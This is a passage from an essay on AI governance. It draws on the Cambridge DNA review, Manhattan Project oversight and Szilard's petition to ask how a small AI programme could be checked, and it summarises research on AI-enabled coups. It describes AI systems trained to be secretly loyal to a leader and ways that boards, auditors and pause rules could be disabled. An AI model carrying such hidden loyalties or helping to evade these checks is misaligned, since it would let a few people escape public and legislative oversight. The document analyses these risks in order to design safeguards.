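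### Why Cambridge could reach a decision

The people of Cambridge also learned of Harvard's plan late and by accident, so late notice alone can't explain why SCoPEx failed. Cambridge residents had several advantages over the Saami and anyone who answers a survey.

The most important difference was in authority. The city could forbid the research under its public-health powers, so Harvard and MIT had good reason to answer the board's questions. The board could also propose conditions and expect the council to enforce them. Harvard's SCoPEx committee could only advise, and the Saami Council could only object. People who cannot attach conditions to a project have little reason to suggest any, and may as well ask for it to stop.

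A city can make a laboratory wait for a citizens' panel, but it has little power to do the same to an AI developer. If it refused permission for a data centre, the company would build somewhere else, as Biogen at first hinted it might. Only a national government, or several together, could make the developer wait.

The board also had access to the evidence, since most of what it needed was public or could safely be shown to nine residents. A panel on AI would need the results of companies' safety tests, and some of these, such as a list of unpatched software flaws, would help an attacker. The panel could still see how many flaws there were, how serious they were and how long repairs were taking. That would be enough to judge whether a release should wait, if independent experts had checked the figures.

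Cambridge's moratorium also had an end date. If the council did nothing, the research would resume, so opponents could not block it by prolonging the review. The SCoPEx committee planned listening sessions in Sweden with no deadline for a decision, and the balloon stayed on the ground as long as nobody decided. A deadline gives the developer some protection against endless delay, and it protects the public if the project cannot start before a decision.

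Finally, Cambridge had more to gain than Kiruna. It got laboratories, and later jobs and taxes, while Kiruna would have had a brief balloon flight. This may explain part of the difference in results, but with so few cases it is hard to say how much.

Even a well-run review might take too long for frontier AI. In the calculation used earlier, a closed group with a 24-month lead would have 15 months left to prepare after a seven-month public review. The review would be worth the delay if it raised acceptance from 0.3 to at least 0.44 (6.6 / 15). With a 9-month lead, the review would use up all the remaining time. Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so a review that began only after the discovery would have left little or no time to act on its result.

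A standing panel could avoid much of this delay. It could hear evidence and set limits before a dangerous capability appeared, then meet for a few days to apply them. But somebody has to maintain such a panel when nothing alarming is happening. By spring 1979, Cambridge's committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce the rules. The city had also repealed those rules by mistake the year before, which was noticed only when Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory.

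## Can a small group be checked from inside?

The Cambridge review took seven months and relied on evidence that the city could safely show to nine residents. A programme with less time or more secrets may have to depend on people inside it to catch mistakes and restrain its leaders. The American government tried this with atomic weapons, first through a committee that advised on how to use the bomb and, after the war, through a congressional committee with access to the secrets.

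### The Interim Committee

Secretary of War Stimson set up the Interim Committee in early May 1945, with President Truman's approval, to recommend how to use the bomb and what atomic policy to follow after the war. It met eight times, according to the Nuclear Museum, and nearly all its members were civilians. Stimson chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as deputy. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and the physicist Karl Compton came from wartime science, Ralph Bard from the Navy and William Clayton from the State Department, while James Byrnes represented Truman. Nobody represented Congress, an allied government or the public.

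Four Manhattan Project physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the committee as a separate Scientific Panel but were not full members. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that officials created the panel partly to appease scientists who were worried about using the bomb first.

On 31 May, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Gosling writes that the group discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it. They objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its power to shock. These were serious objections, but lunch was a short time to consider the main alternative to destroying a city. The committee recommended using the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

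Arthur Compton briefed scientists at the Chicago laboratory two days later, and some of them replied with the Franck Report, which called for a demonstration. In *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, the panel's answer of 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) said they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They also claimed no special competence in political, social and military problems, and Dahl would later say much the same of nuclear experts. But whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was largely a political question.

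The panel also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the committee agreed on 21 June that the bomb should be dropped without warning, and that Truman should mention to the Soviet Union at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. The committee therefore accepted the advice that fitted its existing plan, but only a small part of the recommendation to involve other countries.

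There may have been little left to decide by then. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces an April report in which General Groves told Truman that Japan had always been the expected target. Officers and scientists choosing targets discussed Hiroshima in late April, before Stimson set up the Interim Committee. Historians Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman still made a real choice between diplomacy and force, but Barton Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb.

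One insider, Stimson, did change the plan. He struck Kyoto off the target list because of its importance to Japanese culture and, unlike the physicists, he had the authority to do so. Nagasaki took Kyoto's place, so the number of targets stayed the same.

### What became of Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard tried to reach Truman from outside the committee. In spring 1945 he took a memorandum to Byrnes, who refused to pass it on. Szilard then drafted a petition and softened it several times. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), has 70 signatories and is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

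The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how Szilard's petition failed to reach President Truman. Military authorities stopped its circulation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures, telling him that scientists had no business applying this kind of political pressure. Oppenheimer was himself advising the government on the same question. Compartmentalisation also limited who could sign, because many workers did not know they were making a bomb.

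Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who passed it to the army officer Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

The petition would probably not have changed Truman's mind, since his advisers had recommended using the bomb weeks before. Its route is more instructive, because it had to pass through Groves, whose plan it opposed. Groves was also looking for ways to punish its author, Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter he sent to Churchill's science adviser while the petition was still circulating.

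Other signatories were easier to punish than Szilard, who was famous. Two later lists in the National Archives sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who edited the online text of Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. This is plausible, but the lists do not prove it. Few signatories continued in weapons work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Many could not get security clearance, and others had moral objections.

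### Legislators with access to the secrets

Congress gave itself a more powerful check in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in either group. The civilian commission that ran the nuclear programme had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Most joint committees can only study and advise, but this one could also demand changes by sending bills to both chambers.

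The committee's best-known success came from a visit to NATO bases in Europe in late 1960. Members found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop the pilots or an intruder from using them. Their report helped persuade the Kennedy administration to fit nuclear weapons with coded locks. Ordinary citizens could not have discovered the weak security, and the officers responsible had little reason to publicise it. The committee's 1957 public hearings on radioactive fallout also informed people about a danger that the commission had tended to play down.

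Although the committee was a good check on carelessness, it did little to restrain the nuclear programme's growth and often wanted a larger programme than the commission did. After the Soviet test in 1949, the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, although most of the commissioners and their scientific advisers opposed a crash programme. The committee also promoted civilian nuclear power and backed a 1957 law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. Its members gained influence as the programme grew, and colleagues without clearance could not easily challenge them. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after years of complaints that it was too close to the industry.

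### When leaders no longer need their staff

Formal checks on the Manhattan Project were weak, but its leaders still needed the cooperation of about 130,000 people. AI could remove this need. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that people who seize power have always depended on soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, leak information or work slowly. Leaders who could replace these people with obedient AI would have much less to fear from such resistance.

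Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to a particular person or group, and that loyalty might persist as the system spread through the government and army. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

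A leader who plots with AI instead of many people would be less likely to be exposed. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a plot needs 200 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 98%. If AI does most of the plot's work and only five people are needed, the chance falls to 10%. Using thousands of copies of one AI model would not restore the protection that many independent people provide, because the copies would tend to obey or refuse together.

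An army of machines might have no officers who refuse illegal orders, and it would have no equivalent of Scarry's deserters. This weakens one of Aschenbrenner's main arguments for a government project, that such officers have long restrained the state's use of force.

AI could also strengthen the check. A system trained to refuse illegal orders would have no career to lose by refusing. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build such systems and test them for hidden loyalties. But the protection would depend on who could retrain the system, because a leader with that power could remove every refusal at once.

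### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes merging all Western AGI development into one project, mainly because of the danger of a coup. It compares one project with several on racing, security and concentration of power, and finds that merging would have some advantages.

A merger would end most of the rivalry between Western developers, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Regulation could end some of that rivalry without a merger. Rivalry also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

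The effect on the race with China is less clear. The United States might gain a longer lead by combining its computing power, and so be able to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects or try to delay the American one by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas, and a pause might be politically difficult if politicians had created the project to win a race.

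Security could also get better or worse. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, its extra staff and buildings might give spies more ways in. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the greatest resources and would try harder.

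Concentration of power is the strongest argument against a merger. No Western competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president, leaving fewer independent centres of power. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but the project's leaders might later drop that rule, whereas competing projects need to sell their models to survive.

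Forethought calls the question very uncertain and says its conclusion could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could be made secure, regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or China lacked the chips to respond. The conclusion also depends on a fairly low estimate, below 10%, of the chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is much more likely might accept a higher risk of a coup in return for less racing.

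Events since 2024 do not settle whether a small group can be checked from inside. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 showed that a company with rivals can stop, but the leaders of a merged project would have no domestic rivals.

Forethought expects the quality of a project's design to matter more than the number of projects. It suggests two compromises. A central project could train and test the basic models, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies to develop and sell. Alternatively, several companies could continue but would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Both would leave outsiders with some capacity to resist.

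### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a single government project safer if one is created. She proposes seven features, based partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The proposals rest on expert judgement and experience in other industries, and have not been tried in an AGI project.

Three of them could restrain the project's leaders:

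- **Board oversight.** A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of larger models and some internal uses of them. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. The Interim Committee, by contrast, could only advise.
- **Pause protocols.** Any technical worker could halt a training run briefly, while longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally the board. Developers would have to present evidence of safety before passing certain checkpoints.
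- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would look for failures in the project's safety work, and another would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. A special inspector general could lead the audit.

**Information escalation** would partly restrain leaders too. Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities quickly and could dispute a decision anonymously through a representative. A panel would then have to address the dispute. Such a process would have given Szilard a better route than the one through Groves, if the panel did not answer to the person whose decision he was disputing.

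The plan for automated research would limit how much authority the project gives AI and how much AI may speed up the work. If research went 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. These limits would restrain leaders only as long as the board enforced them.

The other two features mainly concern the world outside the programme. A **geopolitics division** would track Chinese progress and plan for threats such as theft or military attack, though it would also prepare for a coup inside the programme. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the developers so that they could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify hurrying. A **verification project** would develop ways to check compliance with a treaty. It would protect the programme from its own leaders only if they first agreed to limits.

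The board would judge technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to other officials. An AI that reliably obeyed a president might therefore pass every safety test and still be an ideal tool for a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power is largely beyond the scope of her proposals. If Congress followed the models she suggests, the president would also nominate the board's members, subject to Senate approval.

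### What each check could prevent

The first three checks in this comparison work while the programme is running, but the others also depend on people speaking up, laws lapsing or records surviving.

| Check | What it could prevent | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | One person releasing or misusing a system alone | A leader who appoints allies to every post, or engineers who control the locks |
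| Cleared legislators | Hiding a programme from all elected officials | Officials who withhold information, or legislators who become its supporters |
| Outside auditors | Undetected safety failures or hidden loyalties in AI | Whoever can dismiss them or deny them access |
| Protected dissent | A known danger being kept from decision-makers | Superiors who control the channel, or leaders who replace staff with AI |
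| Expiry dates | Emergency powers becoming permanent by default | Legislators who renew them without review, or leaders who ignore the law |
| Later publication | A lasting cover-up | Officials who destroy records or keep them secret |

Divided authority is the strongest of these because the people who share it can block an action without persuading anyone else that it is wrong. MacAskill's plan to split encrypted model weights among several countries is one example. But the holders must be independent of one another. Three officials whom the same president can dismiss offer much less protection than three governments. Leaders could also bypass any such split if they had a complete copy of the weights elsewhere.

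Auditors and legislators can discover what leaders hide, but they need someone else to act on what they find. Auditors who report to both parties in Congress would be harder to silence than those who report only to the project's director. The companies that signed the White House accord have a weaker arrangement, because they hire their own auditors. Many legislators on the Joint Committee became advocates for the programme. To make that less likely, a committee would need independent technical staff and members who are regularly replaced.

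An expiry date on a mandate helps only if it arrives before leaders become too powerful to remove. Aschenbrenner expects the critical period to last about a year, so a five-year mandate could outlast it. A six-month mandate would give legislators an earlier chance to refuse renewal, but it could interrupt urgent defensive work. Congress could reduce this problem by letting defences continue automatically while requiring a new vote to train or deploy a more capable model.

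Publishing records later cannot stop a decision, though officials may behave better if they expect to answer for it during their careers. American nuclear documents take decades to be released on average, which is too long to have that effect. A secret programme could give outsiders some assurance by publishing a digital fingerprint of its decision log each week, as Anthropic does with unreported software flaws. Once the log itself was published, historians could detect any changes made to entries after they were fingerprinted, but not decisions that officials had never written down.
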